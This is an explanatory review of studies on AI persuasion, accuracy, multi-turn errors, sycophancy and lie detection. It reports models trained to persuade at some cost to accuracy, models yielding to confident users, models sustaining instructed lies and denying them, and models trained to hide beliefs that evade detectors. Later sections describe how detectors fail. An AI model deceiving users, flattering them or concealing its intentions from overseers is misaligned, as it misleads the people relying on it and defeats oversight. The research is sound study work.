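In ordinary RLHF, persuasion is at most a side effect of training for approval. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made persuasion the goal. They had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

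They also used a language model with web access to check 466,769 factual claims from about 91,000 conversations. The model scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and 81% of the claims scored above 50, which they counted as accurate. On a sample of claims, the model's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

Additional training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%, according to the abstract. The most effective training method used a reward model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant received the one with the highest predicted effect. WebGPT chose its answers the same way, but used predicted preference instead of predicted persuasion.

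The reward model made two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, more persuasive by 2.32 points on the agreement scale, but lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.22 percentage points. The smaller model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because the reward model was choosing among more similar drafts.

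Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the same two open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This did not make the models significantly more persuasive, but it increased the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points, so training on persuasive material doesn't always reduce accuracy. They don't explain the gain. One possible reason is that many of the imitated conversations came from larger models, which in these experiments tended to be both more persuasive and more accurate than smaller models given the same training.

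Instructions had larger effects. The researchers compared a plain request to be persuasive with seven strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the plain request. But this instruction made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

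The comparison closest to everyday products is between two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. The newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to the training OpenAI gave each version, but outsiders don't know what that training rewarded. Approval-based training may have made the newer model more convincing and less accurate, but changes unrelated to approval could have had the same effect.

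### Why more claims persuade, and why more are false

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that models persuade mainly through information density, the number of checkable claims they fit into a conversation. Strategies that produced more claims also tended to change opinions more (correlation 0.76), but with only eight strategies the estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99). Across all conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and 75% among commercial models. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

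Additional claims can't fully explain the reward model's success. It added 1.15 claims per conversation on average, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The first few additional claims may matter more than later ones, or the reward model may also have selected better arguments.

More claims can mean more falsehoods even if the falsehoods persuade no better than the truth. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise. At 62% accuracy, 25 claims include nine or ten inaccurate ones, while ten claims at 78% include about two. That is more than four times as many inaccurate claims, but only about twice as many accurate ones. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of facts it can state reliably, but the experiments don't establish this.

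The study gives some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasion rather than a cause of it. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also didn't predict greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A reward for persuasion can therefore produce falsehoods without favouring them, if it favours large numbers of claims and doesn't penalise false ones.

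*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders, including championship debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The models wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. To test how much volume mattered, the researchers restricted a model to the debaters' length and speed. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and lost its whole advantage over coached debaters. Because its replies were also shorter and slower, this result can't be attributed to the number of claims alone. In a separate analysis, however, the number of claims was more closely linked to persuasion than the number of words.

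The 2026 study also measured accuracy. Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If raters are like these listeners, their approval can't discourage false claims in a long answer.

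Persuasive models can still be accurate. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. People also make false statements when they try to persuade. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports false statements in 51% of conversations where the persuader was a language model and 49% of those where it was a person. The persuaders who argued for wrong answers made more false statements than the others.

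### Which rewards cost accuracy

The best evidence that training reduces accuracy concerns rewards for changing someone's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned participants to models with and without the persuasion reward model, so the reward probably caused the 2.22-point loss of accuracy. That loss is small, and it comes from two open models instructed to win a political argument. The losses of 10 to 16 points came from prompts telling models to argue with facts, which involved no reward.

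Rewards that can't detect errors cause a different problem. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, they left correctness roughly unchanged but made errors harder for people to catch. Readers are still worse off, because a convincing error does more damage than an obvious one, but a test of accuracy alone would not show this. The programming experiment is better evidence of the problem than the reading experiment, because its reward checked some of what mattered and ignored the rest, as raters often do.

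Training for approval has not been shown to lower accuracy when the person or model giving approval can check the answer. When the reward model had access to the story, RLHF on general preferences raised accuracy by about 23 points. WebGPT, whose raters could check claims against quoted passages, was more truthful than GPT-3, though its browser may explain the difference. The small chat model in the length-penalty experiments described earlier also kept its factual accuracy through RLHF without the penalty. These results suggest that training on human preferences does not always make answers more persuasive at the expense of truth.

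Chandna and colleagues did not test whether such training makes the remaining errors more convincing. That would require repeating Wen and colleagues' human study with a reward model that can read the whole story.

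## How answer length and conversation change the number of errors

The more claims an answer makes, the less likely it is that all of them are true. If each claim has a 98% chance of being true and errors are independent, an answer with n claims has a 0.98^n chance of containing no errors, which is 82% for ten claims, 55% for 30 and 13% for 100.

Real errors aren't independent, partly because a model knows some subjects better than others. Suppose it makes no errors on half of its subjects and gets 96% of claims right on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 98%, and a 30-claim answer still contains 0.6 errors on average, but 65% of such answers are now free of error. Claims can also depend on one another. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get both the birthplace and the career wrong. In both cases errors are concentrated in fewer answers, so more answers are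 entirely correct and the rest contain more errors.

The formula also assumes that accuracy per claim stays the same however long the answer gets. To test this, researchers have to measure accuracy within long answers.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Researchers usually split an answer into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and check each claim against a source. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a Wikipedia page as the source and reports precision, the share of claims that the page supports. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024 along with the LongFact test questions, uses Google searches instead.

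*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes weaknesses in both FActScore and SAFE. FActScore can reject true claims because it checks only one page. In a biography of Lanny Flaherty, it rejected the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, which appears on the film's page but not on Flaherty's. SAFE first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "the film" with a title, and then runs several searches per claim, which takes a long time. Zhao and colleagues built a compromise, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and runs one Google search for each claim that Wikipedia doesn't support. They tested all three methods on 786 claims from biographies, comparing the results with the majority verdict of three people who could search the internet.

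| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

Even BAFE's verdicts differed from people's on more than one claim in ten, which is more than the share it usually marks as false, so its absolute figures are uncertain. Comparisons between short and long answers are more reliable, provided that BAFE's error rate is the same for both.

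Precision alone favours answers that say little, since a model can score 100% with one safe sentence. Wei and colleagues therefore combined it with a measure of how much the answer supplies. The tester chooses a number K of facts that a reader would want. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, with a maximum of 1, and the final score is

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

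Suppose one answer makes ten claims, all true, and another makes 60, of which 54 are true. With K at 60, the short answer scores 0.29 and the long one 0.90, despite its six errors. With K at 10, the short answer scores 1.00 and the long one 0.95. A tester who sets K higher therefore accepts more errors in return for more information.

### Why accuracy falls as answers grow

Zhao and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They changed only the requested length. As it rose from 100 words to about 500, precision fell from 94.5% to 90.5% for the biographies and from 98.1% to 96.9% for the descriptions.

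These averages understate how unreliable the extra text is. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, and the first 100 words of a long biography are as accurate as a 100-word one, then about 10.5% of the claims in the remaining 400 words are false, nearly twice the rate in the first 100.

The researchers tested three explanations, one of which was that early errors lead to later ones. They changed a correct detail in the first sentence of each biography, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from 1942 to 1943, and let the model continue. The first sentence's precision fell by 14 percentage points, but the second sentence's fell by only 0.5 points, and the rest of the biography was slightly more accurate than before. In unaltered biographies, a claim was slightly more likely to be false if the one before it was false (a correlation of about 0.1), but claims further apart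 showed no significant correlation. These correlations compare claims within a single answer, so they don't measure how much errors cluster because a model is more accurate about some people than others.

Another possibility was that models make more mistakes when they have more text to keep track of. The researchers had GPT-4o write a section of varying length on a person's early life, followed by 200 words on their career. The career section was about 92.5% accurate after 100 words on early life and 92.3% accurate after 400.

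The remaining explanation was that the model runs out of facts it knows well. To test this, Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts, and combined the results so that both conditions covered the same parts equally. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when the model wrote about two parts. This fits the explanation, although the researchers couldn't directly observe which facts the model knew. The explanation also fits the drop in accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues saw when they told models to argue with facts.

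### When a short answer is worse

Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) found in *Phare* that telling a model to be brief can make it less truthful when the question contains a falsehood. Phare is a set of tests in English, French and Spanish from Giskard, a company that evaluates AI systems. For one test, the researchers took stories from satirical websites such as *The Onion* and wrote questions that treated the stories as fact.

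In a test of 17 models, 11 did significantly worse when told to be concise than when given neutral instructions, and their resistance to misinformation fell by up to 20%. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a French political party, won the elections. A model replied that Italy would send Carabinieri under a confidential agreement with France, but no such agreement exists. Three of the tested models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judged all the replies, including their own, by majority vote.

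*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) attributes this to a lack of space. A good rebuttal has to point out the false premise, explain the mistake and supply accurate information. A model limited to a few words must either give a short false answer or reject the question and risk seeming unhelpful.

Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because "None, there is no such plan" is shorter than the story about the Carabinieri. An instruction to answer in a few words may also imply that the question has a short answer, which discourages the model from rejecting the question. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking for brief answers while telling models that they may reject the question.

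The two sets of results are compatible, because a model shortening a biography can leave out the claims it is least confident about, while a model shortening a reply to a misleading question may leave out the correction.

The *Phare* results cover only models from early 2025 or before that don't write out their reasoning before answering. In a later edition, *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, Giskard (2025) compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported that none of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor from 18 months earlier. That finding doesn't show whether the newer models still do worse when told to be brief.

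### One task spread over several turns

People often give a chatbot a task in pieces, adding conditions as they think of them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this worsens performance. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, database queries, use of software tools, school mathematics, table captions and document summaries. They split each instruction into "shards", each containing one piece of information, and had a language model play a user who revealed at most one shard per turn.

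In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long it will take Jay to be ready for the snowball fight, and may mention the melting last. A model that answers before learning about the melting will probably answer three hours, and must later redo the whole calculation.

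The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. On average, the models scored 39% lower than when they received the full instruction at once. When the researchers listed all the shards of an instruction in one message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The comparison favoured the conversations in one respect, because a model could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

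Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad runs (the 10th percentile). In conversation, the score for good runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Even splitting an instruction into two messages produced the effect in the two models they tested this way. Turning off the randomness in how models choose words makes single answers much more consistent, but it helped little in conversation.

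The researchers found that models often proposed a full solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own mistaken attempts. Such a solution can be a negligent falsehood in Hilton's sense if the model states it flatly when it could have detected that information was missing. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

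Repeating the information recovered only part of the lost score. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction, 90.9 with all the shards in one message and 59.1 with the shards spread over a conversation. When the user ended the conversation by restating every shard, it scored 76.6, still about 14 points lower than when it received the same list with no earlier conversation. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one with everything in a single message.

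Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models fail because they misjudge what the user wants rather than because they lack the ability to do the task. They report that a method for addressing this mismatch significantly reduced the loss in performance. Models also perform well when the shards are combined, which suggests that they have the ability. But for someone who relies on the answer, a misunderstanding can be as harmful as a lack of ability.

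Newer models still have the problem. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models and a similar set of 627 instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, conversation lowered scores by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest with full instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score dropped least in conversation.

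Li and colleagues also tested how much of the loss comes from the models' own earlier replies. In finished conversations, they replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last one again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, which recovers only about a seventh of the average loss. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that used software tools but fell by 0.133 on programming, where earlier replies may contain useful work. On tasks graded pass or fail, the change turned 51% of failures into passes and 15% of passes into failures.

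The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements may be due to chance, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and the models didn't always give the same result twice. When they repeated 60 of the most influential replacements, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. The results don't support deleting a model's earlier replies as a general remedy, since some of those replies help.

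### The same facts as an essay or as separate questions

Laban and colleagues found one task, translation, in which spreading the input over several turns did not lower quality. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to translate a ten-sentence German document, either all at once or with two more sentences revealed at each turn. Spreading out the text apparently did no harm because the models could translate each sentence largely on its own, and new sentences did not make the earlier translations wrong.

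Separate factual questions, such as where a person was born and where they studied, may behave like the translation task. Asking them one by one might even improve accuracy, since Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more accurate when it had to write less about each part of a person's life. But neither study compared an essay with a series of questions about the same facts.

Comparing errors in an essay with errors in answers to separate questions would need care, because the model chooses which facts to include in an essay. It can leave out a birthplace it doesn't know, but if asked for the birthplace directly, it must guess or admit ignorance. The questions could therefore produce more errors even if asking separately made the model no less accurate on any given fact. A fair test would take the claims from a finished essay, ask about each in a new conversation without revealing the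 essay's answer, and compare the error rates.

### Giving way when challenged

A follow-up message can also make a model abandon a correct answer. Philippe Laban and colleagues found in 2023 that just asking "Are you sure?" often led models to change their answers. Other researchers persuaded models to accept clearly false claims over the course of a conversation. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) describe both findings in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*.

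A model may also defer to the user in its first reply. Le Jeune and colleagues presented false or controversial claims in tones ranging from "Could it be true that..." to "I firmly believe that...". A more confident tone made ten of the 17 models significantly less likely to reject the claim, lowering their accuracy by up to 15%. Dora suggests this may be a by-product of RLHF, which can encourage models to agree with users. But Anthropic's models and the largest Llama models resisted the effect, so developers can apparently train models to avoid it.

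Stengel-Eskin and colleagues developed persuasion-balanced training, which teaches a model both to resist bad corrections and to accept good ones. Training a model never to change its answer would be simpler, but users then couldn't correct its mistakes. They had two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, discuss trivia questions with known answers. At each turn, one model wrote several alternative replies, which produced a tree of possible conversations. When persuading, the model appealed to logic, emotion or its own credibility, and when responding to persuasion, it either resisted or accepted.

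The researchers scored each reply by whether it was correct and by where it led:

score of a reply = (1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0) + the scores of all direct follow-up replies

For example, one question asked which singer recorded three James Bond themes. The correct answer is Shirley Bassey. If one model proposes Paul McCartney, a reply that insists on Bassey gets a point, plus further points if the conversation continues with correct answers. A reply that agrees on McCartney gets none if the conversation ends there. A model that had said McCartney would score higher by giving in to one that said Bassey.

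The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies. The better reply resisted in half of the examples and gave way in the other half. For comparison, they trained other models only to resist or only to give way.

Persuasion-balanced training cut Llama-3.1-70B's rate of adopting misinformation by 38 percentage points, and the model stopped changing its answers when asked whether it was sure. Training models only to resist persuasion also worked well on these tests, as one would expect, because the tests don't penalise stubbornness. On a more informative test that mixed good and bad corrections, persuasion-balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%, while the models trained only to resist held on to wrong answers too often.

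The training also helped models work together. Before training, when Llama-3.1-70B discussed questions with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, their accuracy depended on which model spoke first, falling by 8.7 points with the worse order. After training, the order made little difference, and average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.2%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the trained models changed their answers when they assigned a low probability to their own answer and a high one to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded mattered less. This protects a model from confident users who are wrong, but a model that has learned a common misconception may assign the true answer a low probability and reject a valid correction.

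### Corrections that readers miss

A model that doesn't accept a false claim may still fail to correct the person who made it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respond when a request for information contains a factual error. The researchers turned wrong answers from a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge into 2,685 false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. They either asked the model directly whether a statement was true, or included it in a student's request for study resources or a professor's request for academic papers.

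The models objected to the error in 65.3% of their replies to the student and professor requests. Most models objected less often than when asked directly, so they sometimes failed to use knowledge they had. They also objected less often when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend. In 29.4% of replies, the model both objected to the statement and affirmed it, for example by praising it as insightful, and the affirmation usually came first.

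Starting the model's reply with "Wait a minute" made it object more often. In English, some models then objected as often as they did when asked directly. But some models also objected to more true statements, so part of the effect was greater suspicion in general rather than a better ability to tell true from false.

The researchers showed model replies to 300 English, German and Chinese speakers to find out whether readers notice objections. Participants rated the accuracy of a false statement before and after reading a reply. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutations with no affirmation reliably lowered the ratings. After reading such a refutation, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, and German speakers 43.8%. When the reply only hinted at the error, both figures were below 29%.

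Among Chinese speakers, only replies that first affirmed the statement and then objected indirectly had a significant effect. The groups averaged only 25 people for each language and type of reply, and the Chinese speakers reported more education than the others, so the difference may not come from language.

The length of the replies may have made the objections easy to miss. Replies to the student and professor requests averaged 47 lines, of which only two or three contained an objection. But the researchers didn't vary length, so their experiment can't show whether the same objection would work better in a shorter reply.

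## Checking a claim by questioning the model that made it

A lawyer who doubts a witness can ask for details and check whether the answers are consistent. A witness who made up the story has to make up the details too, and these may contradict the story. Researchers have tried the same approach on language models. It needs no outside source, but it can work only if a model's false claims are less consistent with its other statements than its true claims are.

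### One model examines another

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) had one model cross-examine another. The first model, the examinee, makes a claim, for example that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. The second, the examiner, writes questions to test the claim, and the examinee answers them one at a time. The examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds before declaring the claim correct or incorrect. In this example, the examinee named Hymenaeus when asked who the Greek god of marriage is, so the examiner rejected the claim about Hera. The same model can play both roles if it receives different instructions for each.

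The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets and tested GPT-3, the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta. The table shows the results when GPT-3 examined each of its own claims three times and the researchers used the majority verdict. For comparison, it also shows how many false claims GPT-3 flagged when they only asked whether it was sure.

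| Question set | Claims that were false | False claims doubted when asked "Are you sure?" | False claims rejected after examination | Rejected claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 20.2% | 17.9% | 77.9% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA | 25.8% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 83.1% |
| Natural Questions | 49.9% | 20.7% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| PopQA | 56.1% | 22.7% | 71.4% | 82.2% |

When asked if it was sure, GPT-3 repeated that about four fifths of its false claims were true, but it rejected about three quarters of them after cross-examination. Another method, which rejected claims when GPT-3 had given the words of its answer a low probability, rejected 70% to 86% of the false claims, but 39% to 61% of all the claims it rejected were true.

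Cross-examination also rejected some true claims. The figures in the table imply that it rejected about 5% of true claims on LAMA and TriviaQA and about 20% on the other two sets. One reason is that the researchers counted a claim as rejected if the examiner reached no clear verdict, which happened in 9% to 15% of examinations.

Cohen and colleagues concluded that follow-up questions were important because performance dropped considerably without them. However, they compared the version without follow-ups with the majority verdict of three examinations. Leaving out follow-ups lowered GPT-3's F1 score, which combines the last two columns of the table, by only 0.2 to 3.9 points compared with a single examination. Taking the majority of three examinations instead of one raised it by 4.2 to 9.5 points. If the version without follow-ups was also a single run, most of the improvement came from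 repeating the examination.

ChatGPT also caught about three quarters of LLaMA-7B's false claims. But it could answer many of the questions correctly itself, so it may have rejected some claims because they contradicted its own answers rather than LLaMA's other answers.

The researchers read 96 examinations to find out why the method failed. In about 80% of the examinations where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had answered at least one question incorrectly. For example, one model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six) and gave the same answer when the examiner asked how many it has. Cohen and colleagues suggest that models sometimes have many false beliefs that are consistent with one another, so the examiner has no contradiction to find.

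### Answering without seeing the draft

A model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it instead of checking it. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that addresses this. A single model drafts an answer, writes questions about the facts in it, answers those questions without seeing the draft, and then revises the draft.

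The experiments compared several ways of answering the questions. In the "joint" version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in view. In the "factored" version, it answers each question separately and sees neither the draft nor the other answers. A third version adds a step in which the model compares each answer with the draft and notes any contradictions.

Wikipedia supported 55.9% of the facts in Llama 65B's biographies with no checking, 60.8% with the joint version, 63.7% with the factored version and 71.4% with the added comparison. The average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 with no checking to 12.3 with the added comparison. As a rough estimate from these averages, unsupported facts fell from 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported ones fell only from 9.3 to 8.8.

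Checking removed more correct content from lists. When asked for people in a given profession who were born in a given city, Llama gave an average of 2.95 wrong names and 0.59 right ones. The most precise version of the check reduced these to 0.68 wrong and 0.38 right. The share of names that were right doubled, but Llama gave about a third fewer right ones.

The list test also gives some evidence that models answer more accurately when asked about facts separately. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's original lists were right, but when the researchers asked about each person individually, about 70% of the answers were correct. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but correctly answered "Chicago" when asked where she was born. The difference may be smaller for biographies, because a request for a list pushes the model to supply names even if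 it has none that fit.

The wording of the questions matters too. On a harder list task, 22% of the final names were right with open questions such as "Where was she born?", compared with 19% with yes-or-no questions. In the researchers' examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the fact stated in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true.

None of these versions gives the model new information. PerplexityAI, which searches for sources, was still more accurate about very rare facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data, the method can confirm wrong answers, especially in specialised fields such as engineering.

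### Comparing repeated answers

Another way to look for inconsistency is to ask the same question several times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so their answers vary. A model that has learned a person's birthplace should name the same town each time, while one that hasn't may name several.

Potsawee Manakul and colleagues used this idea in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), which compares each sentence of an answer with other answers to the same request. A sentence that the other answers don't support is more likely to be false. The survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) describes several ways to compare the texts: measuring overlap in word sequences, measuring similarity in meaning, checking whether one text contradicts another, using multiple-choice questions to test whether they give the same information, and asking a language model to judge.

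Asking a language model worked best but took the most computing power. SelfCheckGPT outperformed several methods based on word probabilities, but the researchers tested it on only 238 texts by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. It also scores whole sentences, which can mix true and false claims.

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, measures how much the meaning of the answers varies. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" count as one answer, although their words differ. The method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates

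semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of an answer falling in group c, and the sum runs over all groups. If all the answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If 70% give one birth year and 30% another, it is 0.61. If they are spread evenly over ten years, it is 2.30. A tester can treat answers with high entropy as doubtful.

Repeated sampling only shows whether the model keeps giving the same answer. Cross-examination can also reveal contradictions with related facts. For example, a model might give 2001 as a film's release year every time, but also give 1995 as the year its director died.

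### How much a passed check tells the reader

How much a reader should trust a claim after questioning depends on how often questioning flags false claims and how often it flags true ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false, and questioning flags 70% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. It flags 140 false claims and 80 true ones, so a flagged claim is false 64% of the time. Of the 780 unflagged claims, 60 (8%) are false.

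Bayes' theorem gives the same result using odds. Before questioning, the odds that a claim is false are 1 to 4. Questioning is seven times as likely to flag a false claim as a true one, so a flag multiplies these odds by seven, giving 7 to 4, or a probability of 64%.

Now suppose that the model holds its errors consistently, so questioning flags only 20% of them.

| | 70% of false claims flagged | 20% of false claims flagged |
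|---|---|---|
| Chance that a flagged claim is false | 64% | 33% |
| Chance that an unflagged claim is false | 8% | 18% |

In the second case, passing the check lowers the chance that a claim is false only from 20% to 18%, so a user who takes a passed check as confirmation would be misled. If questioning flagged true and false claims equally often, passing the check would not change that chance at all.

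Consistency is therefore evidence of truth only when a model's errors tend to vary from one answer to the next. A model that guesses a birth year will often guess differently the next time. But a model that learned a popular misconception from its training data may repeat it every time and support it with related misconceptions. Hiding the draft from the model doesn't help in that case, because the model gives the same wrong answer without seeing it.

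More rounds of questioning may not help. If each round had an independent 70% chance of catching each false claim, two rounds would catch 91% of them. But if the model gives varying answers on 70% of its errors and consistent answers on the rest, the first round catches that 70% and the second catches nothing new. Training a model to abstain when its answers vary could also make later questioning less useful, because most of the remaining errors would be consistent.

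### Lies that the model maintains

A model can also be consistent because it is defending a lie. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, counted a false answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under ordinary conditions. They told GPT-3.5 to lie but did not tell it to stand by its lies, yet it did so in more than 80% of cases when they asked follow-up questions. It never admitted lying when they asked "Did you just lie?".

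They therefore asked 48 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the lie. Some were about lying in general, some were factual, and others had no clear answer, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" They asked each question separately, returning to the point just after the suspected lie, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They then combined the answers in a logistic regression:

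P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + w₁x₁ + ... + w₄₈x₄₈)))

Each x is 1 if the model answers yes and 0 if it answers no. The researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b to examples in which GPT-3.5 had lied or told the truth as instructed. Using the detector does not require knowing whether the original statement was true.

Pacchiardi and colleagues measure the detector's performance by AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average AUC was above 0.99 when GPT-3.5 lied on instruction about topics the detector had not been trained on. It was 0.76 in role-plays where the model had a reason to lie but no instruction to do so, such as selling a dog with likely health problems. When the model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, the AUC was 0.42, worse than chance. Using the model's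 probabilities of yes and no instead of its answers raised this to 0.74.

The detector seems to measure whether the model is disposed to keep lying. Its predictions correlated strongly with how often the model lied in later replies. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still rated the model as unlikely to be lying. A model that is mistaken but not lying would probably pass, so the detector can't replace factual checks.

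Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested this detector and three others on newer models. When models lied on instruction, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The researchers also trained 13 models to hide a belief or behaviour, and the models' written reasoning showed that they were hiding something. One model treated the user as a woman and used feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender.

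On these trained models, the median balanced accuracy of the unrelated-questions detector fell from 0.85 to 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers cleared, so 0.50 is no better than chance. The training may not explain the whole drop, because the detector also did poorly when models followed an instruction to hide the user's gender.

Cooney and colleagues' own detector examines the model's internal activity as it answers the question "Did you lie?", so it can detect a lie even when the model answers no. Its accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A model that concealed its intentions in its reasoning could escape detection by this method.

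Users and outside auditors often see only a model's answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie detectors for four language models, varying how much access the detectors had. They found that access to one layer of the model's internal activity was crucial, but further layers added little. More access did not always help detect new kinds of lies. Someone who can only question a model is therefore at a disadvantage in detecting its deliberate lies.

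### Rewarding an honest account afterwards

Developers can reward a model for admitting what it did, instead of trying to detect a lie from outside. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model answers as usual and is then asked for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions and goals that its answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

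A separate reward model scores only the confession, for honesty and completeness. This score does not affect the reward for the original answer, so admitting to cheating does not lower that reward. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, invented facts and other misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time.

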